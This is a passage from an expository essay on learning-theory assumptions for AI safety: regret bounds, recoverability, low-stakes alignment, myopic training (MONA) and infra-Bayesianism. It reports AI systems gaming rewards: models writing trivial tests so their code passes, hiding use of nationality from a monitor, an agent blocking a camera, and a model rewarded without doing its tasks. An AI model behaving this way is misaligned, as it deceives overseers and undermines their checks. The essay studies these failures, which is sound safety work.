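a result that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) attributes to Freund and Schapire. For 10,000 rounds and 1,000 policies, ln N is about 6.91, so the bound is the square root of 34,539, or about 186 errors. The learning rate is about 0.074, and each error costs a policy about 7% of its weight.

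The proof follows the total weight of all the policies. This total can never be less than the weight of the best policy, so it stays fairly high if the best policy makes few errors. But it falls whenever the agent is likely to err, because the agent errs when policies with a lot of weight err. Putting the two facts together limits the excess to

ln N / η + ηT / 8.

The first term is the loss from having to find the best of N policies, and the second is the loss from reacting to every error, including unlucky ones. The chosen η makes each about 93. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) give a looser analysis with ηT/2 in place of ηT/8, which doubles the final bound to about 372.

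The bound doesn't require any policy to be correct or the rounds to follow any pattern. It holds even if an opponent chose the whole sequence in advance to be as difficult as possible. Increasing the number of policies from a thousand to a million raises the bound only from 186 to 263.

### What one irreversible error does to the figure

In an otherwise identical example, a certain action in the first round destroys the plant, after which every action in later rounds counts as an error. The agent takes that action, while the best policy would have avoided it and made no errors in 10,000 rounds.

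The agent makes 10,000 errors. Hedge's bound compares it with the other policies on the rounds that actually occurred, and in 9,999 of those every policy would have erred. The best policy is therefore counted as making 9,999 errors, so the agent's excess is 1, which is within the bound of 186. The bound is useless here because following the best policy from the start would have saved the plant.

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue that the usual definition of regret is inadequate once the environment reacts to what the agent does. Their alternative, policy regret, compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by following another policy from the start. In the example, policy regret is 10,000. They prove that no agent that sees only the results of its own actions can keep its policy regret growing more slowly than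 T if the environment's responses can depend on everything the agent has done.

If the environment's response depends only on the last m actions, a guarantee is possible again. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes a technique that groups the rounds into blocks longer than m. When the agent repeats one action throughout a block, the effects of its earlier choices wear off before the block ends, so it can observe that action's long-run value. The regret bound is somewhat worse but still grows more slowly than T. Limited memory is therefore another form of recoverability, because each mistake stops affecting the environment's responses after m steps.

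### The diameter as a price for mistakes

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how long it takes to recover. For any two states in a finite world, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. The diameter D is the largest of these averages:

D = max over s, s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under π].

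Their agent, UCRL2, knows the number of states S and the number of actions A, but not D. It keeps every world-model that is statistically plausible given its experience so far and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. It recalculates whenever the number of times it has taken some action in some state doubles. UCRL2 has a reason to try an untried action because the action might lead to high rewards. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent instead plans for the least favourable of the world-models it considers plausible.

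With high probability, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most of the order of

D · S · √(AT),

apart from a logarithmic factor. This regret compares the agent with the best policy on that policy's own path, so time spent in a bad part of the world counts in full. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in an earlier conference version under the same title, explain why D appears. Being in one state instead of another can be worth at most D units of reward, since an agent in the worse state could travel to the better one in D steps on average and would miss at most one unit per step. A wrong estimate of where an action leads therefore costs at most D times the size of the error. The errors shrink as the agent gains experience, and adding them up over T steps gives the square root.

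With ten states, ten actions and 100 million steps, a diameter of 20 gives a regret bound of about 6.3 million, or 6.3% of the maximum reward, ignoring constants and logarithms. Once the diameter passes about 316 steps, the bound exceeds the total reward available and gives no information. Jaksch and colleagues also show that for any algorithm there are worlds in which regret is at least of the order of √(DSAT), so slow recovery can hurt every learner, and a better proof could not remove the dependence on diameter.

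A trap has no way out, so D is infinite and the guarantee gives no bound on regret. The guarantee is nearly as weak when a state is almost a trap. If the agent can leave the state with a probability of only one in a million per step, D is at least a million. The number of steps needed to reach a given average regret grows with D². In the same small world, reaching an average of 0.1 per step takes about 10¹⁷ steps, or three billion years at one step per second.

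The theorem still assumes some realizability. The true world must have S states and A actions, and the agent must be able to see which state it is in. The class of such worlds is very large and its members need no prior weights, but it excludes the plant with the hidden trigger if the states don't record the trigger. Auer and colleagues relax the assumption a little by letting the world change a known number of times and having the agent restart on a schedule. Regret then grows like T^(2/3), provided no version of the world has a diameter above D.

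### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In his post *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano gives the best reason to think that recoverability is a weaker assumption than realizability. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so people care only about an AI system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

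When mistakes can be undone, nobody has to foresee the inputs the system will meet. If the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but its developers train it on the new cases and its behaviour improves. The total harm is small because each bad decision does little harm. A designer who relied on realizability would have needed a hypothesis that was right about the new cases before they arrived.

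Christiano's formal version has two quantities. The first, ρ, is the largest difference that one decision can make to expected utility if the system behaves well at every later step. The second, k, is the delay in retraining, meaning that a decision can draw on all the data from up to k steps earlier. The goal is to come within the order of

ρ · k · √T

of the utility that a well-behaved system would have achieved over T decisions.

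Suppose an ordinary decision is worth at most 1, there are a million decisions, and retraining lags ten decisions behind. With ρ = 1, the permitted loss is about 10,000, or 1% of the total. With ρ = 100, it is a million, or 100%.

This definition counts falling into a trap as a loss, unlike regret measured from the agent's present position. Christiano splits the total loss into one term for each decision, and each term compares that decision with a good one, assuming good behaviour follows either one. Harm that no later good behaviour could repair therefore counts against the decision that caused it. A single decision that forfeits the whole future has a ρ of about T, and the bound then exceeds the total at stake however long the system runs.

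Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, has a √T bound only for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped functions with no false minima. Neural network losses are not convex, but Christiano argues informally that roughly the same holds for them. The bound also requires an objective that scores decisions correctly, and he concedes that nobody can calculate the true utility of a decision whose effects take years to appear.

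He also doesn't think that low stakes make a system harmless. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Things could still go very wrong if people didn't understand the pieces. If each of 1,000 changes takes away 0.1% of what people still control, they are left with 37% of their original control, even though they could have reversed any one of the changes on the day it happened.

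*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* interprets Kosoy as saying that a mentor deals with the traps, what remains is low-stakes, and proofs about the remainder still depend on realizability. This is compatible with Hedge's guarantee because Hedge chooses among fixed policies whose errors it can observe, whereas an agent that makes its own plans with false world-models may keep choosing a mediocre plan forever, even in a world without traps. Recoverability limits the damage from each mistake, but it doesn't ensure that a planner stops making them, which is necessary to guarantee high reward but not to guarantee against disaster.

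### A claim about actions nobody has tried

A sceptic can reply that "no action here is irreversible" is a claim about an unknown world, and mostly about actions that nobody has tried. As in Heaven or Hell, an agent can't tell from its record which untried actions lead to traps. If it explores to find out, it is liable to learn about a trap "the hard way", as *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* puts it.

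Even then, the agent may not know that it is in a trap, because no finite wait can distinguish a trap from a situation that takes a very long time to escape. After 1,000 steps without finding an exit, for example, a test at the 5% level still can't rule out an exit that opens with a probability of just under 0.3% per step.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on why people believe the claim. If they believe it because they have judged each action harmless, they need to know where all the traps are. That may take most of the knowledge in a correct world-model, in which case assuming recoverability comes close to restating realizability.

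People often believe that mistakes are reversible because they have a general way to undo them, rather than because they know what each action does. Someone editing a document can rely on a saved copy without knowing what every menu command does, because the copy restores the text whichever command ruined it. This requires one assumption about the saved copy instead of a separate assumption about each command, and it is far weaker than assuming a true model of the user, the software and the text.

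A spam filter plausibly faces a world that is recoverable but outside its hypothesis class. Spammers study the filter and adapt their messages, so, like any agent that has to model other learners, it may have only false hypotheses about them. If it only moves messages to a folder where the user can find them, most of its errors take the user a few seconds to fix.

### Backups, isolation and limits on authority

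The main advantage of the recoverability assumption is that people can often make it true without understanding the agent or predicting what it will try.

Backups directly reduce the diameter. If overseers notice damage within two hours and need one more hour to restore the last good copy, the agent is never more than three hours away from that copy. Limits on authority reduce Christiano's ρ. If a trading program can lose at most €100 a day and its owner checks the account every third day, it can lose at most €300 before somebody steps in. Isolation keeps the effects of a mistake inside the region that the backup covers.

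In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic reports that in February 2026 its staff saw signs that a model, Mythos Preview, was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. They discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training environments. They needed only a saved copy and a symptom that somebody recognized, not a correct theory of how the model would go wrong. But undoing a mistake also depends on noticing the symptom in time. Anthropic also reports that it did not detect a similar tendency in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, it can't use them to undo an error that its staff notice after 45 days.

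Engineers can test a backup by restoring from it and a spending limit by trying to exceed it. Isolation is harder to test because it requires that no action has effects outside the boundary. That is again a claim about untried actions, though a narrower one, since it concerns only whether their effects cross the boundary. Some effects also can't be reversed once they are outside. For example, restoring a computer doesn't make a leaked password secret again or recall a message that was sent.

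Isolation also limits an agent's usefulness. A surgical robot that may operate only on dummies makes no irreversible mistakes, but it also treats no patients. Plaut and colleagues concede that developers could train agents entirely in laboratories where every error is recoverable, but they argue that a sufficiently general agent will still meet new situations once it is deployed. The laboratory guarantee therefore doesn't cover deployment unless the same safeguards apply there.

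### When the boundary is open

As long as recovery remains possible, the guarantees weaken gradually. Doubling the diameter doubles the bound of Jaksch and colleagues, and doubling ρ doubles Christiano's. This no longer holds if there are even a few traps the agent can't recover from, because an agent that explores everywhere is likely to fall into one. If it tries 10,000 different actions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being a trap, it has a 63% chance of falling into one.

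A world with traps can look exactly like a world without them until the agent takes an irreversible action. Sometimes the harm is the first sign of a trap, and even the harm can go unnoticed.

In July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach the systems of three real organizations, first in April. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that supplied the test environment knew about the misconfiguration until a review in July. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything either. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that the company disclosed a fourth incident in September.

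The review found the problem in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs it covered. Someone who carefully read 1,000 of those runs, picked at random, would have had a 96% chance of seeing none of the six. Spot checks are a poor way to look for a rare breach, and Anthropic says it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

An engineer can test whether a connection is open without a model of what an agent would do with it, so the incidents don't show that isolation is impossible to check. No one can test for a missing world-model in this way. Anthropic writes that careful validation of the environments beforehand, and monitoring during the evaluations, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

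Anthropic admitted in its August post that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, where it needed several. If three barriers each fail once in a hundred times, and fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million times. But when everyone involved believes that the environment is sealed, that one false belief can explain why nobody tested the connection or watched the runs as they happened, and why nobody read the transcripts until July.

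## Assuming that only a bounded stretch of the future matters

Some proofs and training methods assume that an agent needs to predict, or value, only the consequences within a fixed number of steps. Limiting what the agent must predict makes its learning problem easier, while limiting what it values removes its reasons for long-term schemes. An agent can have either limit without the other.

### Why "never" is hard to learn

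After many harmless days, an agent may be nearly sure that tomorrow will be harmless and still be far from sure that harm will never come. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) illustrates the difference with ravens. Suppose a Bayesian thinks each raven is black with some unknown probability θ, and spreads the prior evenly over all values of θ from 0 to 1. After n ravens, all black, the probability that the next k are black too is

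(n + 1)/(n + k + 1).

After 1,000 black ravens, the probability that the next k ravens are all black is 99% for k = 10 and 50% for k = 1,000. This probability goes to zero as k grows, so the Bayesian assigns probability zero to "every future raven is black", however many black ravens have appeared.

The cause is misspecification, because an even prior gives zero weight to the single value θ = 1. If the Bayesian puts half the prior on θ = 1 and spreads the other half evenly, the probability that every future raven is black becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n black ravens, or 99.9% after 1,000.

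A universal prior, which gives weight to every program and more to shorter ones, also includes worlds where harm never occurs. If the true world is one of them, confidence that harm will never occur approaches certainty. But Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it can do so more slowly than any computable function.

The reason is that the prior also includes worlds that are harmless until some step N and harmful from then on. The agent can rule out such a world only by reaching step N. The world's weight depends on the length of the shortest program that specifies N, which can be short even when N is enormous. For example, "ten to the power of a billion" is a short description, so a world that turns harmful at that step has a fair amount of weight, and no record of realistic length gives evidence against it.

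No program can take any number m and output a step so late that all the worlds turning harmful from then on have a total weight below 2^−m. If one could, that step would have a short description, consisting of the program and the number m. When m is 1,000, writing it down takes only about 20 bits. For large enough m, the world that turns harmful at exactly that step would therefore weigh more than 2^−m, which contradicts the bound.

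### Why the next few steps are easier

Predictions about the near future improve sooner because the world soon refutes the wrong ones. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a lemma about this for a true world that never gives a negative reward and has prior weight w. At each step, the agent assigns some probability to a negative reward exactly s steps later. The expected sum of these probabilities, over the agent's whole lifetime, is at most

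s · ln(1/w).

If w is 2^−100, then ln(1/w) is about 69.3, so the bound is about 693 for s = 10 and about 69,300 for s = 1,000. With s = 10, the agent can therefore give a false alarm of 10% or more on at most 6,930 steps on average, which is just under two hours at one step per second. With s = 1,000, the limit is about eight days. The lemma doesn't restrict when these steps occur, so a false alarm is still possible after years without one.

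The proof for s = 1 compares the agent with a rival forecaster. The rival copies the agent's forecasts but rules out a negative reward at the next step and rescales the other probabilities. Each time the agent gives a 10% chance to a negative reward and none comes, the rival's probability for what did happen is 1/0.9 times the agent's. These factors multiply, but their product can't grow forever, because the agent's probability for any record is at least w times the true world's, and no rival can beat the true world's probabilities on average. With w at 2^−100, the agent can make this mistake about 658 times before the product reaches 2^100. For larger s the forecasts overlap, so Ebtekar and Cohen sort the steps into s interleaved series and apply the same limit to each.

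In the raven example, when half the prior is on θ = 1, the probability that the next raven isn't black after n black ravens is 1/(n + 2)². These probabilities add up to about 0.645, just below the lemma's bound of ln 2, or about 0.693. Under the even prior, the probability is 1/(n + 2), and the sum grows without limit, though it reaches only 13.4 after a million ravens. The lemma gives no bound in this case because the even prior gives the true world zero weight.

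The even prior example still shows that short-range forecasts can improve without realizability if the class contains hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth. But in the example of the plant with the hidden trigger, neither of the two models is close to the truth on the day the trigger appears, and a one-step forecast fails as badly that day as a long-range one.

The lemma weakens the realizability assumption without removing it. Halving a world's prior weight adds only 0.69 · s to the bound, but a weight of zero makes the bound infinite even for s = 1. By Putnam's argument, every computable Bayesian agent gives zero weight to at least one computable world.

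A limited lifetime doesn't avoid the difficulty. Suppose an agent watches a feed of one bit per step for T steps. Whatever produced the feed, some program lists those T bits, and a universal prior gives that program a weight of roughly 2^−T. The class is therefore certain to contain a correct hypothesis about the feed, but the lemma's bound on the sum of T probabilities is about 0.69 · s · T. For s of 2 or more, the bound is greater than T, which the sum can never exceed anyway, so it gives no information.

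Cohen and Hutter noted in 2020 that the only finite performance bounds known for agents in such general worlds concerned predictions along the agent's own path. The lemma is such a bound, and Ebtekar and Cohen use it to limit how often their Golden Handcuffs agent defers for safety. The agent discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, it looks about 100 steps ahead on average, and this average replaces s.

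Discounting also changes what the agent aims at. Suppose the agent is certain that its best plan will earn the maximum reward of 1 for 700 steps and then −1,024 at every step forever. The plan's value is still about 0.10, above the −1 at which the agent defers to a mentor. The agent hands control to the mentor only when the disaster is about 620 steps away, and by then it may be too late to prevent it.

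### Training an agent to aim at one step

Designers sometimes want an agent to disregard the distant future, because a long plan can earn reward in ways that nobody intended or understands. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method for this purpose, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two coordinated steps.

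Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase the present reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA trains each action a in state s to increase only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must judge without seeing what the action led to, so the agent's foresight comes from the overseer and not from trial and error.

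In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid and correct tests, however little of the task they covered, and another for the share of tests its program passed. Suppose trivial and thorough tests both earn 1, and the program then passes all the trivial tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours trivial tests, which earn 2 in total, over thorough tests, which earn 1.6. MONA judges the tests only by the first reward, which is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't favour trivial tests. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced trivial tests, high measured rewards and bad programs, while MONA produced lower measured rewards but programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

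Another experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The correct decision always agreed with nationality, but agreed with the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any discussion of nationality.

After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the applicant's nationality, yet it hardly ever triggered the monitor. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

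The third experiment allowed longer plans. In a small grid world, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both boxes for a reward of 2, which increases its total reward if doing so takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent with a one-step horizon didn't learn to block the camera, but agents with long enough horizons did.

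These results are good evidence that a short horizon removes an incentive, though both experiments with language models had only two steps. The model's earlier tendencies also mattered. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally rewarded discussion of nationality, but the model with ordinary training still hid it. They think this model already tended not to mention nationality.

They also prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive, when choosing an action, to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval for that action, for instance by persuading a human rater that the action will turn out well.

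### The approver's foresight

Basing an overseer's approvals on results can bring the problem back. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the approval the agent received depended on the resulting decision. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the fixed copy acted on it.

A better forecaster may not help. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why it would succeed.

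If the overseer relies on personal judgement instead, the agent can't learn plans whose merits the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players at the time, but they later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA would rarely, if ever, find such a move. In 2025 they advised against using the method on current systems, whose risks they thought were limited.

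This loss of ability also makes the demand on the overseer weaker than realizability. The overseer can withhold approval from any plan that is hard to follow, so it doesn't need a true model of everything the agent might do. But it must not approve a harmful plan by mistake, which can require accurately predicting the effects of plans that seem easy to follow.

### One step past the horizon

An example shows why a short horizon isn't safe by itself. An agent has to store a toxic liquid underground for 1,000 days, in either a steel tank or a plastic one. It earns a reward of 1 for each day the groundwater is clean, and choosing the plastic tank earns it an extra 0.5 at the start. The two tanks behave identically for 30 days. On day 31 the plastic tank cracks and pollutes the groundwater permanently.

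An agent that counts only the first 30 days compares 30 for steel with 30.5 for plastic, and chooses plastic. Over the full 1,000 days, steel would earn 1,000 and plastic only 30.5. The agent may have a true world-model and know that the plastic tank will crack. Realizability doesn't help, because the crack falls outside what the agent counts. Extending the horizon to 31 days would solve this case, but not one where the tank cracks on day 32.

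The agent might also move its horizon forward each day. On day 2 it would then count day 31 and foresee the crack. This helps only if the agent can still replace the tank, so the approach relies on recoverability.

Let V(x) be the most total reward an agent can still collect after step H if it is in state x at that step. An agent that maximizes reward only up to step H may end in a state with a lower V than the state the best plan would have reached. It loses at most the difference between these two values. There are two ways to keep this loss small.

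One is to keep V nearly constant. If people can take at most c steps to turn any state into the one the best plan would have reached, the agent loses at most c, just as the diameter limits the loss from being in the wrong state. Suppose a crew can clean up the groundwater and install a new tank in five days. An agent that chooses plastic every time then loses five days in every 35, or about 14% of the reward, instead of nearly all of it.

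The other is to have somebody judge the state at step H. If the agent adds to its reward an estimate of V that is never wrong by more than ε, its plan is at most 2ε worse than the best one. For example, an inspector who estimates the value of the remaining days to within 10 units limits the loss to 20 units. MONA's overseer has a similar role but judges each action as the agent takes it.

A bounded horizon therefore needs either recoverability or a good evaluator. An inspector can judge familiar tanks from experience, without a model of the agent's whole world. But estimating V accurately for states nobody has seen may require as much knowledge as a true world-model contains, so the assumption comes close to restating realizability for the evaluator instead of the agent.

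Limiting an agent to short-term aims still has an advantage when the evaluator is fallible. Suppose that one in 1,000 plans that look good has a late effect that harms people and raises the agent's later rewards. An agent that ignores later rewards and chooses at random among the plans that look good picks a harmful one about once in 1,000 choices. An agent that trains on later rewards and tries 5,000 of these plans has a better than 99% chance of finding a harmful one, and it then has a reason to repeat it. The advantage disappears if the harmful plan is also attractive in the short term, as the plastic tank is because it saves money.

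### What designers can verify

Designers choose the length of the horizon and can verify it by reading the training code to see whether any reward after step H affects the update for an action. This is much easier than checking whether a class contains the true world. The check is simple for MONA's one-step horizon, but Farquhar and colleagues warn of a complicated interaction between steps when the horizon is longer. An agent that looks two steps ahead considers what it will do at the second step, and that choice may depend on later rewards.

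The check also covers only the training objective. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have a character of its own and pursue schemes that its training never rewarded. A model that acquired long-term aims in earlier training could keep them while being trained on a one-step objective.

Designers must also decide how much the agent can do in one step. MONA doesn't prevent harm that needs only a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely below the size at which the agent could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. They say this may be a severe restriction for systems far more capable than people, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

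Designers can't check in the same way whether later effects are harmless. No 30-day record distinguishes the steel tank from the plastic one, so they discover the failure only on day 31, when the water is already polluted. A 60-day trial would expose this tank but not one that cracks on day 61. Engineers can age a sample of the plastic artificially, but to know which kinds of ageing matter, they must already know something about what happens after the horizon.

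Overseers have a better chance of limiting the damage if the agent repeats the same choice. Suppose it buries one plastic tank a day. The first crack appears on day 31, when 30 more tanks are in the ground. People can still dig those up if they recognize the cause that day. If they can't, or if there is only one tank, the loss depends on how long the future lasts. With a horizon of 30 days, the loss from the wrong tank is about 970 units over 1,000 days and about 9,970 over 10,000.

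## Using hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A bounded horizon leaves out the distant future, but an agent's hypotheses must still give a probability to everything it might observe within that horizon. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy has developed with Alexander Appel and others, drops this requirement by letting a hypothesis describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. This is the most direct attempt to weaken realizability, because it changes what makes a hypothesis true.

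### A set of distributions as a hypothesis

Suppose an agent watches a feed of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits form a sequence that no program can generate. No computable world-model describes the whole feed, so realizability fails for any class of such models, although a person would soon notice that every other bit is 0.

A Bayesian agent with a small class of hypotheses may never notice a pattern in its data. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 and half the odd-numbered bits are 1, so a quarter of all bits are 1. If the agent assumes that every bit is a toss of the same coin, with unknown bias, its probability that the next bit is 1 settles near 25%, even when that bit is certain to be 0.

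In infra-Bayesianism, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" is the set of all probability distributions in which those bits are always 0. It is true if the real distribution is in the set, whatever the odd-numbered bits are. The agent can therefore have a true and useful hypothesis without modeling the whole sequence of bits.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a general definition of such hypotheses. In each round the agent chooses an action a and then receives an observation. A model M assigns to every action a convex set M(a) of distributions over observations, meaning a set that includes all mixtures of its members. M is true if the observation in every round is drawn from some distribution in M(a). That distribution can change from round to round and can depend on everything that has happened so far. Several models can be true at once,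 such as "every even-numbered bit is 0" and "every fourth bit is 0". An ordinary world-model is the special case in which each set has only one member.

### The max-min rule and what it promises

When a hypothesis allows many distributions, an action has no single expected reward. The agent uses the lowest one:

f(a, M) = min of E_μ[reward] over all μ in M(a).

If it knew M was true, it would choose the action with the highest f. The pessimistic agent of 2020 also maximizes a worst case, but it takes that worst case over complete world-models.

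*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the max-min rule with the Ellsberg paradox. An urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from it is red. If the chance of red could be anything from 30% to 70%, the rule values the bet at $30, and the same bet on black at $30 too. A Bayesian's values for the two bets must add up to $100. People usually pay less for either bet than for one on an urn with 50 balls of each colour, which fits the max-min rule but no Bayesian prior.

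Suppose each round of the bit feed consists of two bits, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered. The agent can bet on each bit or pass. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong bet 0 and a pass 0.5, and the reward for the round is the average over the two bits. Any bet on the odd-numbered bit might lose, so the agent passes on it. The agent bets that the even-numbered bit is 0 and always wins, so the worst-case value is 0.75 per round.

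Regret over T rounds is the gap between this value and what the agent earns,

T · max f(a, M) over all actions a − E[total reward],

in the least favourable environment that M allows. Over 10,000 rounds, the hypothesis promises 7,500 minus the regret. If the odd-numbered bits are actually all ones, a better-informed agent could earn 10,000, but the other 2,500 doesn't count as regret. Kosoy acknowledges that this is a weaker notion of regret. An agent with low regret against every model in its class does at least about as well as the most favourable *true* model promises, so adding a true hypothesis about the odd-numbered bits would raise the promise.

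### What Kosoy and Appel have proved

Kosoy's 2024 thesis applies the idea to a small city where residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The average number of trips by residents is constant but unknown, and the split between the two destinations can change unpredictably. An algorithm sets the traffic lights to keep waiting times short.

If the lights on both routes are red for 30 seconds in every minute, a resident waits 7.5 seconds on average. If they are red for 20 seconds on the beach route and 40 on the cinema route, the average wait is 3.3 seconds for the beach and 13.3 for the cinema. Everyone might go to the cinema, so the max-min rule ranks equal lights above this setting. The algorithm still has to learn how many trips people make, but it doesn't need a model of how they choose where to go.

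For problems of this kind, Kosoy proves that regret over N rounds grows roughly like √N. The proof requires each hypothesis to fix certain averages exactly, through linear equations such as "trips to the beach and trips to the cinema add up to θ". Simple hypotheses that only put a limit on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. This is a drawback for safety because the natural safety claims are limits, such as "harm occurs on at most 1% of days".

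Appel and Kosoy allow any convex sets, including those defined by limits. Their agent forecasts with a kind of prediction market, in which every model in the class is a bettor. If a model is true and the market's forecasts fall outside its sets, that bettor makes a profit on average. The total wealth is fixed, so this can't continue for long. With probability 1 − δ, the total squared forecasting error, measured as a distance from the true model's sets, is at most

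ln(2|H| / δ),

where |H| is the number of models. For δ = 0.01, this is about 12.2 with a thousand models and 19.1 with a million, so adding hypotheses costs little in accuracy. The regret bound also depends on how much reward the agent can lose while its data fail to separate the models, and for some classes this makes learning impossible.

Appel and Kosoy also prove a bound for worlds with S states and A actions, in which the agent starts afresh after every H steps. Over T such episodes, regret is at most of the order of

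H · √(S³AT),

apart from logarithmic factors. With ten states, ten actions and ten steps, this is 1,000 · √T. The promised reward is at most 1 per episode, so the bound gives no information before about a million episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret of the order of √T.

Partial hypotheses can be slow to learn because the data refute fewer of them. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies an agent that, in each round, names a set of labels it considers possible and then sees one label. The agent is correct if its set includes that label and contains only labels that the true hypothesis allows. Depending on the hypothesis class, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds stays constant, grows roughly like √N, or equals N.

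Suppose there are 1,024 kinds of case and 1,024 hypotheses. Each hypothesis requires a label of 1 in a different kind of case and allows 0 or 1 in all others. Even the best learner can make 1,023 mistakes over about a million rounds, compared with at most 10 in the earlier example with 1,024 ordinary policies. A label of 1 fits all the hypotheses, and a label of 0 refutes only one. An agent that names both labels when only 1 is allowed makes a mistake it never detects. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) studies a similar difficulty outside infra-Bayesianism. In its setting, several labels are acceptable, as for a photograph of many animals, but the learner sees only one of those labels.

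All these bounds assume that some hypothesis in the class is true. Kosoy says that her definition of the mistake bound implies realizability, and that preliminary attempts to do without it suggest that the classical methods don't apply.

### How detailed the hypotheses must be

Appel and Kosoy argue that their approach makes realizability "much weaker and more realistic". They say partial models may be much easier to specify and learn than complete ones. A robot could have a precise model of the objects it moves and only loose limits on what people nearby might do.

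In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi agrees with the aim but calls the general guarantees so far "pretty weak". He also points out that some Bayesians can handle the bit feed. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that an ideal predictor with a universal prior learns that the even-numbered bits are constant, even if the others are uncomputable. Matolcsi describes the case where the even-numbered bits are only usually constant as open. The bit feed is therefore mainly a problem for agents with smaller hypothesis classes, including any agent that people can build.

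His main objection is that a true partial hypothesis may guarantee too little to rule out foolish behaviour. Suppose an agent loses 1 point each time it touches a hot stove and 3 points every rainy day, whatever it does. It rains on days whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1, which is about 60.8% of days. The agent touches the stove every day as long as the rain follows this pattern, and stops for good at the first exception. In this world there is never an exception, so the agent loses an average of 3 × 0.608 + 1, or about 2.82, points a day.

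If the agent's only true hypothesis is "touching the stove loses 1 unit, and it can rain on any day", a sensible agent's worst-case loss is 3 units a day. The foolish agent loses less than that, so the guarantee doesn't rule out its behaviour. If the weather breaks the pattern, the foolish agent stops touching the stove, so its regret never exceeds a few units in any weather.

If we add the true hypothesis that it never rains on days divisible by 4 or 9, rain is possible on only two thirds of days, so the worst case for a sensible agent is a loss of 2 a day. The foolish agent loses 0.82 a day more than that, so a low regret bound rules it out. But an agent could still touch the stove on almost 18% of days, because the real weather is a little better than this worst case. If the hypothesis also excludes rain on days divisible by 25, that share falls to just under 10%. To rule out nearly all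 the foolish behaviour, the hypothesis must explain nearly all the good weather.

Matolcsi concludes that an infra-Bayesian agent probably needs a very broad class of very detailed hypotheses, and he doubts that a realistic agent could hold them all. He considers a simpler remedy, a hypothesis that limits the average loss from everything the agent doesn't model. If the average covers a fixed period, such as 100 days, longer and longer runs of bad luck can refute the hypothesis. If it covers the agent's whole life, the agent can't test it in time. For example, an agent would have to spend half its life touching stoves to test the hypothesis that stoves burn it during that half and turn things to gold afterward.

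In the comments, Kosoy replied that an agent has to explore, and that early chemists may also have looked foolish. She thought it natural to assume that a rich but tractable prior exists, since simple deep learning algorithms already work across many domains. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already learned that the stove burns, and that a change in the weather shouldn't remove its reason to avoid it.

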